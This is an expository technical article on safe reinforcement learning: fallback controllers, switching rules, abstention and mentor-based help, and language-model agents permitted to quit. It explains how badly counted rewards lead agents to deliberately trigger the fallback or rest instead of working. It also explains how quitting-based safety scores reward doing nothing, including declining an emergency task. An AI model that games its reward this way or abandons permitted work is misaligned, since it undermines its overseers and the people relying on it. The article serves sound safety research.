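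Another option is to also train the agent on the simulations that many switching rules already run. The program stores the executed action with its real outcome and the rejected action with its simulated outcome. The agent can then learn what an unsafe action does without taking it, to the extent that the model is accurate. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes this method for off-policy algorithms but leaves testing it to future work.

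### What the benchmarks found

In a survey first published in 2022, Krasowski and colleagues compared these records on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions) and trained each configuration ten times, each with a different random seed. They also compared three ways of keeping the agent safe. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, *projection* changes it to the closest safe action, and *masking* lets the agent choose only from safe actions. None of the agents protected by these methods violated a safety constraint.

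Replacement did best on average. When agents were trained on the quadrotor with the proposed action recorded, their average test reward across the five algorithms was −0.18 with replacement and −0.24 with projection (closer to zero is better). The program changed 8 per cent of the actions with replacement and 37 per cent with projection. A likely reason is that projection puts the agent at the edge of what is safe, which leaves it few safe actions on the next step.

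The table shows how the record affected replacement on the quadrotor. Each entry gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of steps on which the program still overruled the trained agent.

| Record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Proposed action with a penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
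| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) |

In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, recording the executed action impaired training with replacement only for PPO, although they report the effect as prominent with PPO rather than confined to it. PPO still had more than four fifths of its actions overruled after training. TD3 and SAC did equally well or slightly better when the executed action was recorded, and DQN scored between −0.05 and −0.07 with all four kinds of record. With projection, recording the executed action lowered the reward for both versions of PPO too, but raised it slightly for the three off-policy algorithms.

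In this table, overruled actions are replaced by random safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues also tested a fixed fallback controller, with which the penalty made more difference. It reduced the share of overruled steps from 27 to 8 per cent for continuous PPO, from 41 to 1 per cent for discrete PPO and from 17 to 4 per cent for SAC, while TD3 stayed at 5 per cent. It also raised the reward in every case except continuous PPO. A good fallback controller can stabilise a quadrotor by itself, so without a penalty the agent has little reason to avoid it. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and training on the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

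Hamilton and colleagues found a similar difference between algorithms in another pendulum task, in which an episode lasts 200 steps unless the pendulum tilts by more than 1 radian. They trained PPO and SAC agents on the executed actions, then tested them without the fallback. The SAC agents lasted all 200 steps, while the PPO agents lasted 65 on average. In a simulated spacecraft docking task, PPO agents trained on executed actions never docked, and the fallback policy intervened on almost every step.

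The newer *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) did not find PPO usable even with penalties. Its agents choose both a control input and how long to hold it before the next decision. Longer intervals save communication, so the agent earns a bonus for them. When the switching rule overrules the agent, a conventional controller takes over at the shortest interval and the agent loses 100 points. It loses 1,000 if the episode ends in a failure. On the pendulum, DQN learned to wait 0.397 seconds on average, close to the maximum of 0.4, while PPO reached only about 0.09. Haroon and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of the penalties, since an off-policy algorithm like DQN can store a rare event and learn from it many times.

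By contrast, Hamilton and colleagues concluded that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a fallback. They penalized interventions far less, by 1 point per step on the pendulum and 0.001 in the docking task. The size of the penalty may explain the disagreement, but neither study varied it. The PPO result of Haroon and colleagues also comes from only one random seed.

### When being overruled pays

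Suppose every step costs the agent 1 point, the discount factor is 0.99, and the goal is worth 50 points. If the agent reaches the goal after n steps, its return is

50 × 0.99ⁿ − (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 = 150 × 0.99ⁿ − 100

For n = 60, this return is about −18. If the program ends the episode when the fallback policy takes over and counts all later rewards as zero, being overruled gives a return of 0. The agent therefore learns to propose an unsafe action as soon as it can. It works towards the goal only when it starts within 40 steps of it, where the return is positive.

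The table compares the agent's options at 60 steps from the goal.

| What happens | Return |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes the task | −18 |
| The fallback takes over and the episode ends at value 0 | 0 |
| The fallback takes 20 steps, then the agent finishes the task | −33 |
| The fallback takes over and the agent waits for ever at −1 per step | −100 |

The incentive comes entirely from how reward is counted. A real robot that brakes and waits is still 60 steps from its goal and has lost time. The most direct remedy is to credit the agent with the reward the fallback policy actually earns, either by letting the episode continue or by adding an estimate of that reward when it ends. SOOPER adds an estimate in its planned episodes. With correct values, the agent needs no added penalty to avoid unnecessary interruptions, because each one delays the goal.

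A penalty is easier to implement, since it requires no estimate. In the example, it has to exceed 18 points at 60 steps from the goal, and 100 points is enough at any distance. However, a large penalty can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a shorter route takes 30 steps, but half the time the fallback takes over on the tenth step and delays the agent by 10 steps. This route is worth about 6 points, so the agent should prefer it to the 60-step route. With a penalty of 100, its value falls to about −40, and the agent takes the longer route even though the interruption does no harm.

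The designer can also shift all the rewards so that the agent never gains by ending an episode early. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 points per step to their pendulum reward, which was otherwise never above zero, because an agent with mostly negative rewards might learn to end its episodes as fast as possible. The shift does little harm there because balancing has no goal that ends the task. It is riskier in a task that ends at a goal. In the example above, adding 1 point per step makes finishing worth 27 points and being overruled worth 0, as intended. If we add 2 points per step instead, each step earns 1, and the agent can collect 100 points by wandering forever, twice what it gets for reaching the goal.

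The opposite mistake is to pay the agent for staying in the safe state. Recovery-based shielding's hopping robot, which earned 1,000 points by standing upright, is an example. If the agent gets c points per step in the safe state, stays for k steps and then does a task worth V, its return is

c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏV

This exceeds V whenever c > (1 − γ)V, for any k. At 60 steps from the goal, where V is −18, the agent gains by resting if the penalty for resting is below 0.18 points per step. This limit rises with distance from the goal but never exceeds 1 point, so applying the ordinary penalty of 1 point per step to resting removes the incentive to rest at every distance.

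Because the condition does not depend on k, limiting the length of the stay does not remove the incentive to rest, but it does limit how much training time the agent wastes. Like the insulin pump's timer, the limit should be part of the state, and the agent must not be able to reset it. A limit is also useless if the state outside is still too dangerous to enter, so the switching rule has to keep checking the agent's proposals after the time is up.

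### SAILR: ending the episode on purpose

Ending the episode can work well if the rewards suit it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with an algorithm called SAILR. When the fallback policy intervenes, it guides the real agent to safety, but in the learner's data the intervention appears as a move into an absorbing state with a reward of −1. Because task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can never gain by triggering an intervention.

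The switching rule compares the estimated risk of failure if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy with the risk if it follows the fallback policy immediately. The program intervenes if the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η. For example, if braking now carries a risk of 0.1 per cent and accelerating before braking carries a risk of 3 per cent, a threshold of 1 percentage point leads to an intervention. The fallback policy only has to be safe when followed from the start of the episode.

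The learner then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without constraints, so any standard algorithm can solve it. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy whose return in this problem is within ε of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove two results about this policy when it runs without the fallback:

- Its return in the real task is lower than that of any comparison policy by at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the probability that the program would have overruled the comparison policy at some point.
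- Its risk of failure is at most that of the fallback policy plus ε.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the program would overrule the best policy in 1 per cent of episodes, the first result allows a loss of 2 points plus ε. At 50 per cent it allows a loss of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The result allows these losses because the agent never explores beyond an intervention.

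The second result is hard to apply in practice, because ε is measured in points of return while the risk lies between 0 and 1. The risk is guaranteed to rise by no more than 1 percentage point only if the learned policy comes within 0.01 points of the best return, on a scale that goes up to 100. A designer can hardly verify this for a neural network. In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR, using PPO as its learning algorithm, had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard methods and produced policies that could run safely on their own.

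### Whether agents come to depend on the fallback

A trained agent depends on the fallback if it cannot work safely and successfully on its own. Hamilton and colleagues tested for this dependence in 880 agents, trained in 88 configurations with ten random seeds each. They ran every agent 100 times with the fallback and 100 times without it. The agents either controlled the pendulum or docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that became stricter near the target.

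The next table shows results for PPO agents trained on their proposed actions in the docking tasks. One kind of switching rule simulated the fallback policy, and the other checked a safe set the designers had defined in advance.

| Task | Switching rule | Penalty | Success with fallback | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulates the fallback | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% |
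| 3D docking | Simulates the fallback | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking | Checks a defined set | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking | Checks a defined set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the fallback, more often with PPO than with SAC, and less often if they are penalized when it intervenes. SAC hardly ever learned to dock in any configuration, so the comparison between the two algorithms relies mainly on the pendulum results. On the pendulum, SAC agents trained without a penalty appear to have failed only one of 1,000 tests without the fallback, and those trained with a penalty none.

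A high success rate can hide an agent's dependence on the fallback policy. The agents in the fifth row docked about equally often with and without the fallback. But without it they broke a safety limit on 155 of 230 steps on average, compared with about 1 of 703 steps for the agents in the last row. The agents trained without a penalty had learned to fly too fast and relied on the fallback policy to slow them down.

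Hamilton and colleagues say that the random seed determined whether a particular agent became dependent. The wide spread of results they cite is weak evidence for this. They report a standard deviation of 0.47 for a success rate of 34 per cent, but any set of yes-or-no results with that average has the same standard deviation. It could come from ten agents that each succeed a third of the time, or from a few that nearly always succeed and others that nearly always fail.

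The 2026 study by Haroon and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the seed matters, because it reports the spread across seeds. At the end of training on a cart and pole, the program overruled three DQN agents on 11.6 per cent of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. No share can be negative, so one agent must have been overruled on about 31 per cent of steps and the other two on less than 4 per cent. When Haroon and colleagues instead kept the best version of each agent found during training, the average fell to 0.04 per cent.

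In their ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, they apparently trained new agents with the fallback and its penalty switched off. The results therefore show how much the fallback helped training, but not whether a trained agent still needed it.

| Task | Average interval, trained with fallback | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
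| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The agents trained without a fallback acted more often and, on the cart and the quadrotor, strayed two to three times as far sideways. They were also trained without the penalty for unsafe proposals, so this comparison can't show which of the two mattered. In a related comparison, Haroon and colleagues kept the penalty but let the agents carry out unsafe proposals. These agents still chose intervals 21 to 52 per cent shorter than agents with a fallback, and on the quadrotor they exceeded the safety threshold on 35 per cent of steps. In these tasks, then, agents learned better when unsafe proposals were overruled as well as penalised.

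Hamilton and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. Agents that trained without a fallback but received a penalty for each violation were consistently among the best when tested alone. Such agents break the constraints while they learn, which is acceptable only in simulation. When training must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining a fallback with a penalty. They also found that switching fully to the fallback policy trained better agents than correcting each action as little as possible, probably because switching intervenes later and leaves the agent more room to explore.

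### Testing for dependence

The simplest test is to count how often the program overrules the trained agent. If it never does so during a run, the run would have been identical without the fallback. Haroon and colleagues trained an agent to control a three-dimensional quadrotor, and the program never replaced the agent's actions in 100 test episodes. If the episodes are independent, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that the program intervenes in fewer than about 3 per cent of episodes under the same conditions.

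Switching rules are often stricter than necessary, so the fallback may intervene when the agent would not have failed. To check, the designer can repeat the run in a simulator from the same starting state, with the same disturbances but without the fallback, and compare the outcomes. The comparison should cover task success and every safety limit, or it will miss agents like the speeding spacecraft.

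The designer should also train with more than a few seeds. If one training run in ten produces a dependent agent, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten runs will produce none, and the designer needs 29 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The designer still has to test the particular agent that will be used, since other seeds only show how reliable the training method is.

Tests under normal conditions can miss dependence too. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass in the cart-and-pole task by 30 per cent, the program overruled an agent on 13.9 per cent of steps, although it had rarely intervened at the normal mass. Training with masses that varied by up to 40 per cent removed this sensitivity with little loss of performance.

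Switching off the fallback may be too dangerous on a real machine. The designer can still count its interventions and, with an accurate model, simulate the rejected actions from recorded states.

### If the fallback stays in place

Dependence on the fallback is most serious if the fallback will not be available after training. Wagener and colleagues give the example of a safety check that needs too much computation to run outside the training facility. A robot may also learn in a laboratory with motion-tracking cameras, or with a person ready to take over, and then have to work without them. The agent then has to be safe by itself, so it needs a penalty or a method like SAILR during training, and a test without the fallback before deployment.

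If the fallback remains in place, the agent and the fallback work as one controller and should be judged together on safety and task performance. An agent that drives fast because the fallback brakes reliably is not necessarily badly trained. Frequent interventions still take time and energy, and they wear out equipment if the fallback action is a hard stop.

Frequent interventions also weaken the protection that the fallback provides. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 interventions and every failure leads to an accident. An agent that needs it once an hour will have an accident about every 14 months of continuous operation, and one that needs it 100 times an hour about every four days. The designer should therefore limit the rate of interventions, even if the fallback is permanent, and monitor it during operation. A rising rate may be the first sign that the machine or its surroundings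 have changed.

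## Doing nothing, stopping or asking for help as the safe action

When a program that answers letters or moves files does not know what an action will do, it can decline to act, end its task or ask a person. Each of these can serve as a fallback action, but only if nothing goes wrong afterwards. Designers of drones and robot arms can use physics to check what happens after braking or hovering, whereas much of the theory of abstention assumes that abstaining is safe.

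### An emergency stop that works everywhere

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest assumption of this kind. Their agent has an emergency stop â that takes it from any state back to the starting state s₁:

P(s₁ | s, â) = 1 for every state s

Every other action has an unknown safety cost between 0 and 1, which must not exceed a limit b. The program estimates this cost as μ(s, a), with a margin of error Γ(s, a). With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true costs lie within their margins. The algorithm, MASE, works as follows:

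1. In each state, the program lists the actions for which μ + Γ is at most b.
2. The agent takes an action from this list. Any standard learning algorithm can decide which one.
3. If the list for the next state is empty, the agent uses the emergency stop and begins a new episode.
4. The program then records a reward of −c/Γ_min for the action that led to this state, where c is a positive constant and Γ_min is the smallest margin among the actions available there.

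With c = 1, the penalty is 2 if Γ_min is 0.5, and 20 if it is 0.05. Early in training, the list may be empty only because the program has too little information, so the penalty is mild. Later, an empty list is more likely to mean a real dead end. As the margins shrink, the program also recalculates its stored penalties so that outdated values don't distort learning.

The program is provably safe because every action on the list has a cost of at most μ + Γ, which is within the limit, and the emergency stop is safe by assumption. In this model, no state makes failure unavoidable. Even a tightrope walker who has lost balance can press the stop and be back on the platform. The program therefore only has to look one step ahead and never has to find a way back.

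On a real machine, such a stop would have to take effect instantly. A car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall one metre away will hit it before it can return to its starting place. A simulator can reset the car, but a person coming to help needs time to arrive. SOOPER's fallback policy, by contrast, has to obey the same dynamics as the learner. Wachi and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that safety is usually worth a human intervention. They acknowledge that interventions can be too expensive in hazardous places, where the agent would have to learn its own way back to the start.

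In two simulated navigation tasks, each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode may cost at most 20. MASE stayed within this limit in every episode, while two standard methods that limit only the expected cost exceeded it repeatedly. After training, MASE earned less reward than those methods. The emergency stop was probably a large part of why MASE stayed within the limit. The program caps every estimated cost at 1, so if costs are not discounted, it permits any action while the total cost is at most 19. Once the total reaches 20, practically no action qualifies and the episode ends. The test therefore shows that ending episodes can enforce a cost limit, but it provides little evidence of how well the program predicts danger.

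### Abstain or commit

A universal stop is more realistic when the agent's actions do not affect the situations it meets later. A program that reads X-rays can leave a difficult image to a radiologist, and the next image arrives regardless. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, model this setting as a contextual bandit. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input x, a point in n-dimensional space. It can then *abstain*, which earns 0, or *commit* to a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

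The origin represents a familiar input, where committing earns a positive reward, and the distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. An agent that abstains does not learn what committing would have earned. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses by not making the best choice in every round. The aim is sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

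Two negative results limit what any algorithm can achieve. First, suppose that committing on input x earns 1 − L‖x‖ and that the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever the input, then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard bandit algorithms that begin by trying every action once fail in this way.

Caution also fails to help if every input is far from the origin. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T, where committing earns either 1 or 1 − LT, and the agent cannot tell which until it commits. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment loses 999 points in the bad case, and abstaining in all 1,000 rounds forgoes 1,000 points in the good case. If both cases are equally likely, the agent loses at least about 500 points on average whatever it does, and this loss grows in proportion to T.

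Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore learns only near the origin:

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and covers it with small cubes whose sides have length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. It abstains on every input outside these cubes.
3. Inside a cube, it commits and records the rewards until their average is so low that committing there must be harmful, even allowing for noise and for differences within the cube.
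4. From then on, it abstains in that cube.

This algorithm keeps trying until it has evidence of harm, whereas the methods that explore outward from a safe set require evidence of safety before each trial. It relies on the radius to limit the damage. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the radius is 9.2, so a single trial can lose about 9 points.

For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of the order of

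(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · ν̄(ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and ν̄(ln T) is the probability that an input lies at least ln T from the origin. The first term comes from trials inside the ball, and the second from opportunities that the agent misses outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, because no round earns more than 1. If L + σ² is 1 and we ignore constant factors, the first term falls below T only after about 24 million rounds in one dimension and about 10²⁰ rounds in two. The algorithm may do much better than its bound.

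A more basic problem is that the radius grows with T. In a longer task, the agent accepts worse mistakes because it has more rounds to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, an error is irreparable only for a fixed T. An agent can't make up for a fatal accident however long the task is, so the designer would have to cap the radius where lives are at stake.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

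This agent stays safe by abstaining, but it never learns about distant inputs. Some such limit on learning is unavoidable, because Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated unless they find near-maximal reward forever. A slightly weaker version of their theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

The theorem need not apply to an agent that stops exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to "from the start". With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability that it will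 ever earn 1 is 1/103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455 per step, so the agent stops trying it. This is sensible if trials are dangerous, but the agent may miss a large reward.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, either a person or an existing controller, choose its actions. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when doing so should yield more information about the world and the mentor's policy. The total information to be gained is finite, so the probability of handing over falls to zero, and in the limit Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor. The mentor can be mediocre at the task but must not cause the disaster. Mentee cannot be implemented exactly because it keeps a probability for every computable environment, but in a simple simulated environment, an approximation did better than both its weak mentor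 and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

A mentor could instead veto the agent's dangerous proposals. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise danger, because a veto interferes less with an agent that is doing well. However, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and so may not see the danger when the agent proposes that sequence.

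### Deciding when to ask

An agent that cannot weigh every possible world needs a simpler rule for when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between inputs. On each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. The *local generalization* assumption is

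|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

This means the mentor's advice for x′ is almost as good in a similar situation x. If L = 0.1 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, following that advice in x adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. They divide the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice in one section does not help the agent in the next. With f sections, a wrong action has a risk of catastrophe of L/(2f) in the middle of a section and zero at its edges. Suppose L = 1, and the agent faces a million random inputs in 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 sections and guesses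 wrong in about half of them. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of limited complexity. Plaut and colleagues measure complexity by the VC or Littlestone dimension, which describes how many arbitrary patterns of actions the policies in a class can reproduce. (With the VC dimension, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) A class of policies that each switch action at one threshold has VC dimension 1, whereas the class with 10,000 independent sections has VC dimension 10,000. Their algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and does the following on each step:

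1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights.
3. If the mentor has already recommended that policy's action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits how much risk each one adds. For one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and L = 1, the proof allows about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent's total risk is then about 1 percentage point above the mentor's, and it asks for help about 100,000 times. As the number of steps T grows, the added risk shrinks like T^(−1/3) and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/6). In n dimensions, the exponents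 are −1/(2n+1) and −1/(4n+2). For ten dimensions and a million steps, these formulas give an added risk of 52 percentage points and requests on 72 per cent of steps, so the guarantee means little unless the agent runs for far longer.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent acts in a Markov decision process that may contain traps, can have infinitely many states and never restarts. Its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The mentor's reward is measured on a separate run from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap early counts as a failure even if it then earns as much reward as the trap allows.

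### When the mentor is slow or the agent does not ask

In these proofs, the mentor's availability replaces the safe absorbing set. The agent can ask for help in every state and gets an answer before anything changes, so it may enter any situation the mentor can handle, much as a drone may fly anywhere from which it can return to a hover. Plaut points out in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that people respond slowly. Until help arrives, the agent has to act cautiously, for instance by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. It therefore still needs a state in which it can wait, with a dwell time longer than the mentor's response time.

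Response times depend on how many agents share a mentor. Suppose a mentor takes two minutes to answer a request and 100 agents each ask once an hour. The mentor answers 30 requests in the first hour, which leaves 70 waiting, and the last of these waits another 140 minutes. Even if each agent rarely asks for help, it can wait too long for an answer, as some Waymo cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

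The theory also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut describes a test of this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When Plaut's group moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent ask for help, and asking gave a mentor control for the rest of the level.

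Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability, and under the other, it asked at random on each step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Asking at random on each step works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so becomes more likely to ask. By then, it has already pursued the wrong goal. That is harmless in CoinRun, but the rule would be useless if reaching the wrong goal were itself the accident.

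### Language-model agents that may quit

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions such as sending an email, running a command or transferring money. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such agents are safer if they are allowed to quit. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. The users mean no harm, but their instructions leave out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

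Twelve models did the tasks with three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting, and the simple prompt told the agent that it could quit at any time. The specified prompt required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or if it needed more information to act safely. It did not have to quit if it could first gather that information safely. In the Bitcoin example, the baseline agent sent the money to the first address. The agent with the simple prompt noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. The agent with the specified prompt stopped and asked the user.

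Qwen 3 32B, itself one of the tested models, rated safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, specified prompt | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, specified prompt | Tasks quit, specified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
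| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Across all twelve models, the specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17, so permission to quit has less effect than instructions about when to quit. Some models lost more helpfulness than the average, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its score. All the tasks have a gap in their instructions, which favours quitting, so they do not measure how often the same agents would needlessly abandon ordinary work.

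It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from quitting. Plaut, who supervised the study, notes that it lacks a comparison with a prompt that only asks the agent to be careful. Something else seems to have contributed, because Llama 3.3 70B's safety score rose by 0.10 with the simple prompt even though it quit none of the tasks. GPT-5 quit 12 per cent of the tasks with the specified prompt. No task can gain more than 3 points, so quitting could have raised its average by at most 0.35, and the actual rise was 0.33. Either GPT-5 quit almost only tasks on which it would have scored zero, or the prompt also made it more careful in the tasks it finished. Chance may explain part of these changes, because each model did each task only once per prompt.

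Another weakness of the safety score is that it counts only harm from actions the agent carried out, so an agent that does nothing gets the full 3 points. ToolEmu's tools include an emergency dispatch system, and an agent that declined to send an ambulance because the address was unclear would score as perfectly safe.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping is safe only if everything else keeps working without the agent. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 files to a new server, deleting each original after copying it, and quits after 4,000. Neither server has all the files, so programs that look for them in one place fail. If an agent locks a database record and quits without releasing the lock, every program that needs to change the record has to wait. If an agent answering emergency calls abstains because it does not understand the caller, it leaves nothing half-finished, but the patient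 keeps getting worse.

For an agent that works through software, the safe absorbing set contains the states in which nothing fails if the agent takes no further action. The simplest design keeps the agent inside this set throughout the task, so that it can quit after any step. The file migration allows this if the agent works in a different order:

1. Copy all the files to the new server and leave the originals in place.
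2. Compare the copies with the originals.
3. Change the one setting that tells other programs which server to use.
4. Delete the originals after a waiting period, for example 30 days.

Until the third step, other programs use the complete old set, and afterwards they use the complete new one. If someone discovers a fault during the waiting period, changing the setting back restores the old files, though not any later edits. (Files that change during the copying need a second pass or a short freeze.)

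Some operations are unsafe to stop halfway. If an agent stops a bank transfer after taking money from one account but before adding it to the other, the money disappears. Databases therefore group such changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The database undoes an unfinished transaction even if the agent has crashed. This is more reliable than instructing the agent to clean up before it quits, because an agent that quits because it is confused may also clean up badly.

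Locks need a time limit for the same reason. If a lock expires after 60 seconds unless the agent renews it, an agent that quits blocks other programs for at most a minute. But an agent that only paused may resume and overwrite a record that another program has since locked. The storage system can prevent this by giving each new lock a higher number and rejecting changes that carry an earlier number.

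Long tasks also need checkpoints, saved states that the system can return to. Returning takes time and access rights, so the agent needs a reserve of both, like a drone that keeps enough charge to land. If its permission to change the system ends at 3:00 and restoring the last checkpoint takes ten minutes, it must decide by 2:50 whether to restore it.

Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password. The designer can have the agent finish all reversible preparation first, then ask for approval before each irreversible step. The mentor then sees the finished email or the exact amount, which is easier to judge than a plan. If the connection breaks during a payment, the money may or may not have been sent, so both stopping and trying again are risky. Giving each payment a unique number makes it safe to try again, because the bank can recognise a repeated request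 and ignore it.

None of these measures makes it safe to abstain from an emergency call, because the delay itself causes harm. As a fallback, the agent has to hand the call to a human dispatcher, and if nobody accepts it within a few seconds, the system has to pass it to someone else. The agent should take such calls only while a dispatcher is free, just as a drone should hover over water only while it can still reach the shore.

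Designers can test these measures on a copy of the system by ending the agent's process during and after each step and checking whether everything else still works. Tests of the agent itself should include tasks in which doing nothing is harmful, so that an agent cannot get a perfect safety score by always quitting.
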